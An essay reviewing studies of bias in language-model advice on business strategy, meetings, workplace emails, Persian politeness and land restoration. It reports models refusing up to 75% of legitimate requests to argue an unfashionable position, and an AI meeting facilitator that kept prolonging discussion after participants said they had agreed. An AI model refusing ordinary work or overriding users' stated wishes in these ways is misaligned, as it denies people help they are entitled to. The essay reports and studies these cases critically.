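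Some of the models' leanings are also reasonable defaults. Only one company in a market can have the lowest costs, so most companies that try to win on price will fail. Differentiation may therefore be the safer recommendation when the adviser knows little about the business. Giving companies the same recommendation doesn't have to make them alike, since ten bakeries told to differentiate can each do it differently.

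The preference for the long term is easier to fault. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen summary, it appeared even when short-term measures could decide whether a company survived. A company that can't pay next month's wages needs cash, and a ten-year brand plan won't provide it. Researchers could distinguish bad advice from merely repetitive advice by testing models on cases like this one, where experienced managers agree beforehand on an unfashionable answer. Giving the same cases to human consultants would show whether models follow fashion more than the people they might replace.

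### Answers that recommend both

Outside an experiment, few managers insist on a one-word answer. When the researchers didn't force a choice, models often recommended both options, such as a distinctive product and the lowest costs. Romasanta and colleagues warn against these "hybrid" answers because a company that tries to do everything can end up with no clear priorities. For example, a company that tries to compete on both quality and price will struggle to undercut its rivals if it spends more than they do on materials.

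For other pairs, doing both is ordinary advice. Most companies have to run their existing business while developing the next one, and management scholars call organisations that do this well "ambidextrous". A company might sensibly centralise purchasing and let local managers decide on hiring. An answer that recommends both is evasive if it doesn't explain how to divide money and attention between the two aims, so judging whether it is evasive requires reading the whole answer.

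Hybrid answers also mean that forced choices may exaggerate the bias users encounter. A model that always picks augmentation when it must choose one option might otherwise give a manager a long discussion of the merits of each.

Romasanta and colleagues suggest using models to widen the range of options and leaving the decision to people. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a working paper on a randomised trial with 305 MBA students, supports the first half of that advice. Students who had help from a language model came up with more alternatives, though choosing among them is still the harder task.

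### Strategy with a score

Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, got around the lack of a right answer by having models play Back Bay Battery, a business simulation that many business schools use in teaching. The player controls a company's research budget for eight rounds. At the start, an established technology brings in about 80% of the revenue and a new one about 20%. The player has to decide how much to invest in each without knowing how the market will develop. Allen and McDonald disguised identifying details so that models could not rely on anything they had read about the exercise.

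The study compared 34 models with 249 MBA students, using a score that combined total profit, total revenue, and revenue from the new technology at the end. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, and several other models from around early 2025 also beat the students' average. Later and generally more capable models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below that average. These later models earned high profits but put too much into the established technology and too little into the new one.

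This is nearly the opposite of what the forced choices would suggest. Models that recommend the long term in the abstract neglected it when they had a budget to spend. The contrast is sharpest for GPT-5, which was in both studies, because ChatGPT was the system that leaned toward exploration. A model's stated preference for a popular idea may therefore be a poor guide to its decisions when it is given figures. A manager who pastes in a spreadsheet could get very different advice from one who asks a general question.

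The score counts growth in the new technology as a goal alongside profit, so an owner who mainly wanted cash might have preferred GPT-5's performance to the students'. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) notes another limitation, which is that a simulation has payoffs fixed in advance, whereas real strategy involves events whose outcome nobody knows. The newer models handled one demanding exercise badly, but this does not show that they give every company short-sighted advice.

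### Business writing or post-training

Romasanta and colleagues attribute the models' leanings to training text. Words such as "augmentation" and "collaboration" have pleasant associations in current business writing, while "commoditization" sounds like failure, and models pick up these associations. McBride (2026) argues more generally in *Mean Articulation Machines* that both the strengths and the weaknesses of language models come from their sensitivity to how often patterns occur in their training data. McBride's argument is conceptual, and Romasanta and colleagues did not examine a corpus, so their explanation remains untested.

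The explanation is still plausible. Myntti and colleagues showed that the genre of pretraining text can change a model's abilities, and an author who wants to sell a management book has little reason to recommend being cheap and ordinary. Even a slight bias in the text could be enough, because a model's advice can be more uniform than the text it was trained on.

But one of the models' preferences, for incremental change over radical innovation, fits badly with the idea that they follow buzzwords, because business writers have celebrated disruption for decades. Developers train chatbots to be measured and to avoid recommending reckless risks, which would explain the preference at least as well.

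The wording of the options could also produce some of the effect. Few executives would call their own strategy commoditization. The strategy scholar Michael Porter, who considered competing on cost respectable, called it "cost leadership". If the prompts used the less flattering word, models may have been reacting to the label. Repeating the experiment with "cost leadership", or with a plain description of a company that sells decent goods cheaply, would show how much of the preference depends on the wording.

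Post-training is the main rival explanation. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) compared Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters, before and after post-training on 20 business dilemmas. Each dilemma had a cautious option and one that served the company's commercial interests. In one dilemma, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can keep producing while it monitors the levels or stop to find the source. Park presented each dilemma 50 times in a neutral form, then added pressure toward the commercial option by mentioning duties to shareholders, a financial crisis or aggressive competitors.

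| Model | Dilemmas where it favoured the cautious option | Average share of cautious answers | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before post-training | 10 of 20 | 49% | 20 of 30 |
| Llama after post-training | 19 of 20 | 89% | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 100% | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 1 of 60 |

The last column covers only the dilemmas in which a model first favoured the cautious option, each tried with three kinds of pressure. A reversal means the commercial option became the more common answer.

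Park concludes that post-training creates firm defaults that a company can't undo by rewriting its prompts. The comparison shows that post-training changed the answers, because the pretrained model was the same. It is weaker evidence that the pretrained Llama had no business leanings. In the ten dilemmas where it leaned towards caution, it chose the cautious option only 58% of the time on average, and in the other ten the figure works out at about 40%. A small pretrained model that could barely do the task, and picked a letter almost at random, would produce similar numbers.

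Park also gives a formula for how far a model's answers must move before its recommendation changes. If the model picks its favoured option with probability p, the distance to an even split is

distance = −½ × ln(4 × p × (1 − p))

The distance more than triples, from 0.51 to 1.61, when a model favours an option 99% of the time instead of 90%, although two such models would usually give the same answer if each were asked once. Pressure reversed the post-trained Llama's choice at least once in four of the ten dilemmas with a distance below 1, and in none of the nine with a greater distance. Models may also have started out almost unanimous on the two strategic choices that no prompt could shift, which would help explain why the prompts failed.

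A second test gives better evidence of the pretrained model's leanings. Park had both versions of Llama rank five groups (shareholders, employees, customers, local communities and sustainability) in eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs. The model put shareholders first in 69% of rankings before post-training and 28% after, while the share putting customers first rose from 8% to 42%. The pretrained model had a clear preference here, probably learned from its training text, and post-training replaced it with another. If the same happened with augmentation and collaboration, counting words in business articles would not predict the finished chatbot's advice.

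Business text is also an incomplete explanation because models differ from one another. In the pilot replication, Claude refused 75% of instructions to argue for the unfashionable side, while GPT-4o refused 27.5%. Claude was especially reluctant to argue for ruthless competition. The pilot's author attributes this to post-training but didn't test the idea. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that models' willingness to cooperate in strategic games varied by developer and generation. GPT-5 Mini chose its own gain over cooperation 33 times as often as GPT-4o Mini. The available management writing can't have changed that much between the two. However, OpenAI may have changed its pretraining text as well as its post-training, and a model may act differently in a game than it would advise a company to act.

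### Advice on a late project

These experiments reveal little about national culture. In *Cultural Framing in AI-Generated Project Recovery Advice*, Jayasundara (2026) tried to test its influence by asking GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro for a plan to recover a project that was two weeks behind schedule and had a fixed deadline. Jayasundara asked each model three times for each team location, which was the United States, Japan, India, Sri Lanka or the United Arab Emirates. Two people scored the 45 answers from 1 (highly collectivist) to 5 (highly individualist), and their scores agreed well.

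ChatGPT's advice was the most individualist, averaging 4.2, followed by Gemini's at 3.1 and DeepSeek's at 2.1. ChatGPT tended to recommend putting named individuals in charge of tasks, while DeepSeek tended to recommend joint committees and formal procedures.

ChatGPT's five country scores average 3.96, not the reported 4.2, and the other two averages are also slightly too high. Some scores on the study's second scale, which measures how structured and risk-averse the advice is, look impossible because three answers scored in whole numbers can't average 2.4 or 4.9, even if both coders' scores count separately. The scoring rules also treat "top-down directives" as a sign of individualism, though a strict hierarchy fits a collectivist workplace just as well.

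Jayasundara also concludes that all three models were more individualist than Hofstede's scores would predict for India and Sri Lanka, and suggests Western management literature as one possible cause. But DeepSeek's advice was, if anything, more collectivist than predicted. It scored 2.3 for India and 1.8 for Sri Lanka, both on the collectivist side, while Hofstede's scores convert to about 2.9 and 2.4 on the same five-point range.

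The study is therefore too weak to support a claim about Western business text. The ranking of the three models is a little more trustworthy than the averages because it was the same in all five countries. All three models gave their most collectivist advice to the Japanese team, although Sri Lanka and the Emirates are more collectivist than Japan according to the Hofstede scores in the study.

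## Meetings and messages at work

Advice about a meeting depends on what the meeting is for. In some meetings, people arrive with different views, debate them and leave with a decision. In many Japanese companies, the organiser visits colleagues one at a time before the meeting, hears their objections and changes the proposal until everyone can accept it, so the meeting only confirms the result. The Japanese word for this groundwork, *nemawashi*, originally meant preparing a tree's roots before moving it.

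An adviser who had read mostly about debates would tell the organiser to circulate open questions, invite everyone to speak, ask somebody to argue the opposite case and finish with a vote. In a meeting meant to confirm an agreement, this would reopen a settled question and embarrass whoever had settled it. The adviser would probably also take silence for boredom, fear or poor preparation, and suggest calling on the quiet people by name. But they may be quiet because they gave their views before the meeting. One of them may also still object but not want to say so in front of the director, and the organiser would then learn more by asking privately afterwards than by asking in the meeting.

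Meeting customs vary within Japan and the West as well as between them. Plenty of Japanese teams argue in meetings, and American directors often find out how their colleagues will vote before a board meets. Quakers make decisions without voting and treat silence as part of the process. An adviser therefore has to find out what kind of meeting the user is planning, and users seldom explain what seems obvious to them.

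### The lack of a direct test

No study found so far compares models' advice on agendas, voting, consensus or speaking order across cultures, or tests such advice for cooperatives, religious bodies or village councils. Models prefer collaboration between companies and, in the family audit, were cautious about challenging a manager, but neither finding shows how they would advise someone to run a meeting.

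The study closest to this topic is *Decoding the Mind of Large Language Models* (Hirose and Uchida, 2025), which put 436 yes-or-no questions to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash in Japanese, English, Spanish and French. A few were about meetings, such as whether everyone should have an equal chance to speak and whether the majority opinion should prevail. Across all the questions, GPT-4o mini's answers in Japanese correlated with its answers in the other languages at 0.58 to 0.64, while its answers in the three European languages correlated with one another at 0.79 to 0.84. The gap for Gemini was similar but smaller.

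The gap is weak evidence of a cultural difference. In Japanese, GPT-4o mini tended to answer yes even to opposite versions of the same question, and Hirose and Uchida think the structure of the language matters more than culture. They also found that GPT-4o mini often changed its answer when the user stated the opposite opinion, especially in the European languages. A chair who mentions wanting a vote may therefore be encouraged to hold one. A yes or no about majority rule in general is also very different from advice on what to do at a particular meeting.

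A model that can describe Japanese meetings may still give poor advice about one. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' written rules, gives an example of a good reply to a question about how Japanese and American business meetings differ. The reply mentions formality, hierarchy, consensus and slower decisions, but not that people may have decided before the meeting starts, which is what an organiser most needs to know.

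*AI Tour Meeting* (2026) examines speaking order in groups made up only of language models planning a trip. When the models' preferences conflicted, the group accepted proposals from the second and third speakers more often than those from the first. Most of the first speaker's successful proposals came after it had asked the others for their views, which is a small version of *nemawashi*.

A better test could borrow the method of *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which had simulated users from ten East and Southeast Asian regions ask 18 models for practical help over several messages. Each user had customs and taboos that the model had to infer from the conversation, and a judge model that had the full list scored the help. In a test about meetings, the user could ask for an agenda and mention in the third message that the director has already spoken to every department.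 A good adviser would then take any vote off the agenda.

### Letting a model run the discussion

Researchers have studied models that take part in meetings more closely than models that give advice about meetings. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments at Google DeepMind in which 879 participants, in groups of three, decided how to divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities.

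Each group went through three rounds. In each, the members divided a budget among three charities on their own, discussed it in a text chat for five minutes, then divided it again. The more closely a group's members agreed at the end, the more weight their choice had in the final payout. The smaller experiment compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. In the larger one, with 675 participants, each group had one round with no facilitator, one in which Gemini summarised the discussion, and one in which Gemini looked for common problems in group discussion and stepped in when it found one.

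Facilitation did not significantly improve consensus. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose by 7.1 points without a facilitator, 7.1 with the problem-spotting facilitator and 8.5 with the summarising one. There was little room for improvement, because agreement after a discussion without a facilitator already averaged 95.9. The task therefore can't show whether a model would help a group that really disagreed.

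Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many wrote that it made sure everyone was heard. But they rated how heard they felt at 4.4 out of 5 with either facilitator and 4.5 without one, and members' message counts were about as uneven as before.

The facilitators also changed where some of the money went. The average share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-spotting facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. Parisi and colleagues suggest that facilitators gave extreme proposals extra weight by repeating them. In one chat from the smaller experiment, a member suggested giving 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to housing for orphans. Another had split the money evenly between the animal charities but offered to change. Gemini repeated both proposals and asked whether the group wanted to leave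 the orphans out. The first member then switched to the even split, and Gemini put it to the group.

Repeating extreme proposals could push a charity's share up or down, so the fall may not reflect any view about women's causes. The analysis of individual charities was exploratory, and another experiment would need to confirm it. But a shift of five points matters if a company or council believes its facilitator is neutral.

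Parisi and colleagues recruited fluent English speakers through Prolific and reported no comparison between countries, so their study did not test culture. However, their instructions for the problem-spotting facilitator show how one idea of a good meeting can get into such a system. The instructions list two behaviors as problems: quick agreement without stated reasons, and a member staying quiet while others talk. In a meeting after *nemawashi*, both would be signs that the groundwork had succeeded. Gemini flagged quick or unexplained agreement 636 times, more than a third of all the problems it identified, and uneven participation 277 times.

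The researchers wrote those instructions, drawing on studies of how groups make bad decisions. Barkin and others suspect that such habits come from the model's training text, but with instructions like these, a developer could build the habits of a debating culture into a product even if the underlying model had no leaning.

A facilitator can also prolong a debate without being told to distrust agreement. *PTFA* (2025) describes one that was supposed to collect ideas and then help the group agree. Instead, it kept asking for ideas until the 20 minutes ran out, even when people told it they had reached a consensus they were happy with. In one discussion, its late suggestions split a group that had already agreed, and the members had no time to agree again. The developers blame the model's poor ability to recognise what stage a discussion has reached, which is a more likely explanation than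 cultural bias.

### Asking people whether they feel left out

Software could ask people why they are silent instead of guessing. Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Observe, Ask, Intervene*, building a "virtual co-host" for video meetings that looks for signs of a problem, privately asks the people affected whether they see one, and acts on their answers. The prototype followed fixed rules, so it provides little evidence about the effects of training text, but its design is a reasonable way to avoid misreading silence.

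The researchers tested the co-host with 68 people in 12 groups, seven of which had it. People liked being asked before it acted, and they rated meetings with it as better. But the hosts and the people who talked too much explained away its criticism.

All the participants were English speakers based in the United States. Houtti and colleagues warn that the questions may not get honest answers where power distance is high. If the company's software asks a junior employee whether the director talks too much, the employee has a good reason to say no. The co-host would then record that there was no problem, which is worse than not asking, because the organiser would have apparent proof that nobody minded.

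Rank was also an obstacle in their next study, at a small consulting firm. In *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams*, Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Emily, a chatbot that runs on GPT-4o mini. After a meeting, Emily privately asks each person for feedback. Before the next meeting, it passes the feedback on anonymously, asks the recipient to set a goal, and then asks about a time when they fell short of it. In a laboratory test with 28 people, this made speaking times more even and improved the meetings.

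At the consulting firm, ten people used Emily for several weeks, mainly to reflect on their own behaviour. They did not want to upset the hierarchy or their relationships, and they found anonymous feedback hard to judge without knowing who had given it. Emily's private talks before a meeting look a little like *nemawashi*, but that practice works because the organiser knows who objects and how much each objection matters.

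Speaking time, which Emily uses as a starting point for feedback, may also be a poor measure of participation in some places. In *TEIDAN* (2026), a collection of recorded group conversations, Japanese speakers took shorter turns than English speakers, and listeners often added a brief response or example before the main speaker had finished. The researchers suggest that this pattern keeps the group aligned and is not simply a sign that Japanese participants speak less. The comparison is rough because the Japanese speakers were members of the same laboratory, while the English speakers were strangers to each other.

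### An American email to a Japanese supervisor

Messages are easier to test than meetings because native speakers can read and judge them, but they carry similar risks. If an American asks whether a report will be ready by five, a Japanese colleague who doubts it may answer "It is possible", and the American may take that as a yes.

Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, used five invented emails from a subordinate to a supervisor, written by American employees of a large technology company. The writers asked for a deadline extension, declined an event outside working hours, disagreed with an unrealistic timeline, apologised for sending incorrect data and gave thanks for an approved proposal. GPT-4.5 translated each email into Japanese with three prompts:

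- The plain prompt only asked for a translation.
- The audience prompt told the model that it was a translator with a strong background in Japanese business etiquette and that an American subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor. It asked for a polite tone that would sound natural at work.
- The etiquette prompt added a paragraph of rules. These covered surnames and job titles, standard opening and closing phrases, honorific language, indirect refusals and frequent apologies.

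A Japanese native speaker then marked features of politeness and directness in all 15 translations. In a separate study, 50 native speakers rated each translation from 1 to 7 on how appropriate it was and how willing they would be to do what it asked.

| Version | First names | Words that intensify thanks or apologies | Appropriateness | Willingness to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English originals | 10 | 6 | – | – |
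| Plain prompt | 10 | 7 | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Audience prompt | 0 | 12 | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Etiquette prompt | 5 | 12 | 5.83 | 5.64 |

With the plain prompt, the model changed little. It kept the supervisor's first name, adding a respectful ending such as *-san*, and dropped nearly all the pronouns, as Japanese usually does. With the audience prompt it switched to surnames. With the etiquette prompt it also used job titles and gave the sender's full name, and these full names account for the five first names in the last row. The etiquette versions also contained more self-criticism. In the request for an extension, the sender blamed their own failure to check properly, whereas the original blamed an out-of-date dashboard.

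The etiquette prompt's rules included some of these features, so their appearance partly shows that GPT-4.5 can follow instructions. The ratings are better evidence, and they show real but small differences. Readers gave even the plain translations 5.5 out of 7 for appropriateness, and the most detailed instructions raised that rating by only 0.3.

*Prompting for Pragmatics* (2026), the journal version of the study, describes a threshold in which both longer prompts beat the plain one, but the detailed etiquette rules did not significantly improve on the audience prompt. That reading may be too strong, because in the 2025 figures the rules added 0.11 points for appropriateness on top of the audience prompt's 0.20, and a study of five emails could easily miss a gain of that size. On willingness to comply, only the etiquette prompt clearly beat the plain one. The audience prompt also did much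 more than identify the reader, so the study can't show that a single line about the recipient would be enough.

GPT-4.5 adapted how the senders expressed themselves much more than how directly they made their point, and measured directness hardly changed between prompts. A translator also has to assume that the email should be sent. An adviser who knew the office might suggest mentioning the delay to the supervisor in person first, but nothing in the three prompts encouraged the model to consider that.

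### When models agree on what a good email is

English-speaking workplaces have varied habits, and models could make them more alike. For *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 emails through a game in which the player is a human resources officer at a fictional technology company. In one of its five scenarios, the player must refuse a new engineer a private office without dampening his enthusiasm for the job. GPT-4o plays the recipients and decides whether each email succeeds.

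Human players succeeded 23.5% of the time, compared with 48% for Qwen 3 and 54% for Kimi K2, the best models. The models' emails were nearly all formal and empathetic. People's emails varied much more, though perhaps more than they would in a real office, because some players became curt after repeated failures. When models rewrote human emails, they made them more formal and empathetic, and the most unusual emails changed the most.

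Having a model rewrite an email often helped. In the private office scenario, emails written by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded 40% of the time, but nearly all the human emails that these models rewrote succeeded. An employee would therefore have good reason to use a model for a difficult message, even if everyone in the office ended up writing in the same voice.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared how different models judged the emails. The larger models' judgments agreed more closely with one another, reaching about 0.5 on Krippendorff's alpha, halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Larger models also tended to judge subtler emails more favorably than smaller models did. For example, smaller models gave favorable judgments to emails that reminded the engineer of his higher salary, while larger models gave unfavorable ones. The researchers describe the larger models' judgments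 as favoring tact, which they defined themselves for each scenario, but mentioning the salary might seem merely frank in another workplace.

This agreement among models could make messages at work less varied if employers use models to sort, summarise or assess them. Suppose any one model has a 40% chance of marking down an unusual but sensible email. If three companies use models that judge independently, the chance that all three mark it down is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. If the models always agree, the chance is 40%. Writers who notice this will stop sending such emails, and later models may then train on the emails people still send.

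This is still a prediction, because the study took place in a game. Larger models may also agree more because they are better at applying the scenario's stated goal, in which case some of the agreement reflects competence. An alpha of 0.5 also leaves a lot of disagreement.

### Polite but wrong

A formal and empathetic style won't suit every workplace, because being polite sometimes means not taking an offer literally. In Iran, a taxi driver may tell a passenger at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time." A foreigner might thank the driver and leave without paying, but an Iranian would usually recognise the offer as *taarof*, a system of ritual politeness built on offers, refusals and insistence, and insist on paying.

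*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 450 short role-plays, many of them set at work. In one, a boss who is getting coffee offers some to an employee, who is expected to decline at first. In another, an employee brings everyone a traditional drink after a meeting, and the chief executive is expected to accept because a refusal could seem disrespectful. Five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, played the person who had to respond. GPT-4 judged whether each reply matched the expected behaviour, and its judgments agreed with human ones on 94% of a sample of 50. The researchers also gave 30 of the scenarios to three groups of 11 people.

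| Who answered | Correct where taarof was expected | Correct where it was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as foreigners, or slightly worse. Their high scores in the last column don't show much understanding, because someone who takes every offer at face value will often be right when taarof is out of place. Native speakers also disagreed with the expected answer nearly a fifth of the time, so 100% would be the wrong target.

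An automatic classifier rated 84.5% of the replies from Meta's Llama 3 as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of its replies were correct when taarof was expected. A company that checked its chatbot only for politeness would miss most of these errors.

Some correct replies also came with bad reasons. In one scene, a woman offers a co-worker some of her lunch. GPT-4o declined, as taarof requires, but explained that sharing food would be inappropriate "given our genders". The expected behaviour did not depend on gender, and a real colleague could well have been offended.

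Translating the scenarios into Persian raised accuracy where taarof was expected by about 33 percentage points for GPT-4o, 32 for DeepSeek V3 and 25 for Claude. Removing the words "in Iran" from the English version hardly affected these three models. In the family audit, by contrast, naming the country often changed the advice and switching the language did little.

One possible reason is that taarof consists largely of set phrases. People use these phrases constantly in Persian conversations, which a model can draw on when it replies in Persian, while English writing about Iran more often describes the custom than shows it in use. The difference would then be due to genre as well as language. Nobody has tested this explanation. The role-plays also differ from advice, since a model that accepts the free taxi ride when playing the passenger might still explain taarof correctly to a visitor.

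Further training on Persian text did not by itself improve Llama 3's handling of taarof. Dorna, a version trained this way, scored 40.7% where taarof was expected, slightly below Llama 3. Examples of the custom helped more. On a set of test scenarios, Llama 3 improved from 37% to 58% when the prompt included 12 examples, and to 79% after direct preference optimisation on pairs of suitable and unsuitable replies. It also improved slightly where taarof was out of place, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything. But the training and test scenarios came from the same collection, so the model may do less well with real colleagues.

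## Land restoration and planning decisions

Most writing about land comes from people who study or administer it, such as researchers who publish field trials, government agencies that publish plans and land registers, and conservation charities that report to their donors. Few of these documents record the customary rules that apply to much of the world's land. A village may let one family farm a field, another pick fruit from its trees, and herders graze cattle there after the harvest, all without a written agreement. If the state's register lists the field as vacant public land, a model trained on the register could tell a developer or a charity that the field is free to use.

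Some knowledge about land is missing from training text because people choose not to share it. A community may keep quiet about a burial ground or a medicinal plant because outsiders would come looking for it.

### Thirty questions about restoration

Two large studies of ChatGPT's advice on land tested models from 2023, so their results are now history. In the first, Danilo Urzedo and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, put 30 questions about ecological restoration, the repair of damaged ecosystems, to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They asked each question 1,000 times and published their analysis of the 30,000 answers in 2024. CSIRO's *Study finds that AI chatbots neglect diverse sources of conservation expertise* summarises the work. There were ten questions on each of three themes, and the researchers coded each theme differently:

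- **Knowledge:** These questions asked for experts, literature and projects. The researchers counted the countries in the answers, compared the counts with how much land each country had pledged to restore, and checked 150 of the named experts by hand.
- **Organisations:** Software picked out the names of organisations. The researchers dropped any that appeared fewer than ten times, sorted the rest by type and mapped the connections between them.
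- **Techniques:** The researchers searched for words for ecosystems, kinds of plants and restoration methods. A program then classed statements about each method and its effects as positive, negative or neutral.

About 66% of the experts were based in the United States and 3.6% in low- or lower-middle-income countries. Ten people accounted for half of all mentions. Of the 150 experts the researchers checked, 57 had a false name or affiliation, or no connection with restoration.

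The answers covered 145 countries, but about two thirds of the evidence in them came from the United States, Canada, Europe or Australia. Almost a quarter of the 81 countries with official restoration pledges never appeared. ChatGPT neglected the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania and the Central African Republic, which together plan to restore more than 16 million hectares by 2030.

ChatGPT named 265 organisations. Indigenous and community groups received 2% of the mentions, compared with 9.8% for the World Wide Fund for Nature alone and 22.4% for government agencies. The descriptions of Indigenous and community groups were often generic.

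Planting made up 46% of the mentions of restoration techniques, while direct seeding and agroforestry (growing trees alongside crops or livestock) barely appeared. Trees accounted for almost 92% of the mentions of plants. Grasslands made up 14.6% of the mentions of ecosystems, and savannahs and drylands only 0.3% each. Only 2.3% of the content was about the harmful effects of restoration.

CSIRO also reports that more than two thirds of the answers relied on male academics at American universities. The detailed figures contradict this, because 68% of the experts were men but only 66%, just under two thirds, were based in the United States.

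A larger problem is the lack of a benchmark for judging the answers. If most people who publish on restoration in English work in the United States, a list that is two-thirds American may be a fair answer to a question about the field's leading experts. Restoration pledges are a poor benchmark, because a government can promise to restore a million hectares before anyone in the country knows how to do it. The study also asked about restoration in general, so it recorded default answers, and someone who described a particular valley might have received quite different ones.

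### What changed with GPT-4

In the second study, members of the same group put 20 questions to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, again asking each model every question 1,000 times, for a total of 40,000 answers. They checked whether the first 100 different experts that each model recommended were real.

| Measure | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts based in the United States | 73% | 57% |
| Share of country mentions that went to the top 8% of countries | 72.2% | 75.5% |
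| Share of country mentions that went to high- and upper-middle-income countries | at least 88% | at least 88% |

GPT-4 was 32.8% more accurate about experts. It mentioned 33 countries that the older model had left out, dropped only four, and named twice as many organisations. But its mentions were slightly more concentrated on the leading countries than the older model's. Countries new to the list of experts made up only 9% of it. Indigenous organisations' share rose slightly, to 10%. The first study's figure was only 2%, perhaps because the questions and categories differed.

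GPT-4's answers were therefore longer and more accurate, but they drew on largely the same people's experience as before. A developer who checked only how many countries a model can discuss would have recorded a clear improvement.

No one appears to have repeated either study on a model from 2025 or 2026, so it is not known whether current models still recommend trees as heavily. In *Emerging Applications of Large Language Models in Ecology and Conservation Science*, a review of 123 documents, Mammides, Gu and colleagues still cite Urzedo's study when they warn that models under-represent minority voices. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), on models' environmental attitudes, also relies on earlier work for the point that models often lack informal, undigitised and Indigenous knowledge.

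Environmental Health News' *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* describes a study of four chatbots and nine environmental issues. The chatbots proposed incremental solutions, favoured Western scientific perspectives and largely ignored Indigenous and local knowledge. Models also favour incremental innovation in business, which suggests that their caution may not come from environmental writing in particular.

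*Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025) reports that models tend to reproduce imbalances in conservation knowledge, which favours well-known mammals. But on questions about where species live, the models were more accurate for amphibians (59.2%) than for mammals (51%). The researchers note that amphibians often have small ranges, which global assessments have mapped systematically. A modest amount of well-organised information may therefore help a model more than a lot of popular writing, though small ranges may also be easier to describe.

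### Trees on a savannah

Trees would naturally grow on less of the world's land than ChatGPT's answers implied. Mongabay (2025), an environmental news site, describes a study that used machine learning to estimate what land would look like without people. Trees would grow on 43% of it, grasses and other short vegetation would dominate 39%, and 18% would be largely bare.

A landowner in the Cerrado, Brazil's savannah, might ask how to restore 50 hectares of worn-out pasture that was once open grassland with scattered shrubs. An answer based on tree planting would recommend raising native tree seedlings, setting out about a thousand per hectare, keeping fire and cattle away, and counting the survivors after three years. If the trees thrive, they will shade out the native grasses and the animals that need open ground will leave, yet the project will be judged a success because it is measured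 by how many trees survive.

An adviser who knew savannahs would first ask what grew on the land before the pasture. The adviser might then suggest removing the imported pasture grasses and sowing native grasses and shrubs. Because many savannah plants are adapted to fire, the adviser might perhaps also suggest burning the land at intervals, whereas the tree planter would advise keeping fire out.

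Recommending native species wouldn't solve the problem. According to Mongabay's *Study maps tree planting risks and rewards for climate and biodiversity* (2026), some projects have failed an international biodiversity standard because they planted native trees in grassland and displaced the species that lived there.

The planting plan could also harm people. Fencing the land would shut out herders who depend on its grass in the dry season. In parts of Africa, planting a tree is a recognised way to claim the land beneath it, so a charity that hands out seedlings may start a dispute over who owns a field. A chatbot that considers only the ecology of restoration is unlikely to mention either risk.

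### Tested evidence and local rights

A model's reliance on research from rich countries is defensible. Careful field trials are expensive and take years, and universities in those countries have run many of them. A landowner may be better off with a method that researchers have tested than with one that a model mentions for geographical balance. Local practice can also be wrong, so a model that treated every tradition as proven would give bad advice.

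But this defence doesn't fit ChatGPT's answers very well. Ecologists have published many warnings about planting trees in grassland, so answers that reflected the science accurately would have mentioned harm more than 2.3% of the time. Urzedo told CSIRO that tree planting is a simple message for mobilising the public and has attracted most of the international money for restoration. ChatGPT may have learned to favour tree planting more from campaigns and press releases than from field trials. That would be a genre imbalance within environmental writing, but this explanation is untested.

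A trial also shows what worked at its own site. *To restore a forest, know when to step back*, from Harvard's climate institute, the Salata Institute, notes that ecological data are patchy and that models may favour familiar species over poorly studied ones. It describes a proposal in which people set the goals, AI helps to interpret the data, and much of the forest is restored through natural regrowth. In some places the best advice is to plant nothing, but few organisations have a reason to publicise that advice.

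The people with a claim to the land have to settle whether a charity has the right to fence a pasture, and whether the chief who agreed to it had the authority to do so. No amount of research on seedling survival can answer those questions, and a lack of published work on people's claims doesn't weaken them.

No study found so far directly tests models' advice on land tenure, the rules about who may hold, use and pass on land. In a small exploratory study, *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot about "development" and argued that the answers reproduced Western-centric ideas. Researchers could test advice on tenure by asking a model whether a family that farms under customary rules should apply for an individual title. A title can help the family borrow, but it can also extinguish a neighbour's grazing rights or leave out a widow whose claim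 depended on custom, so a good answer would include a question about who else uses the land.

### Planning questions from two countries

Urban planning has attracted more research. In *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on 405 scenarios in American and Chinese contexts. They based the scenarios on planners' exams and university courses. Where necessary, they replaced Chinese institutions with American counterparts, such as China's sequence of planning permits with the American sequence of use permits, site approval and building permits. A model judge scored the more factual answers, and five experts assessed the more analytical ones.

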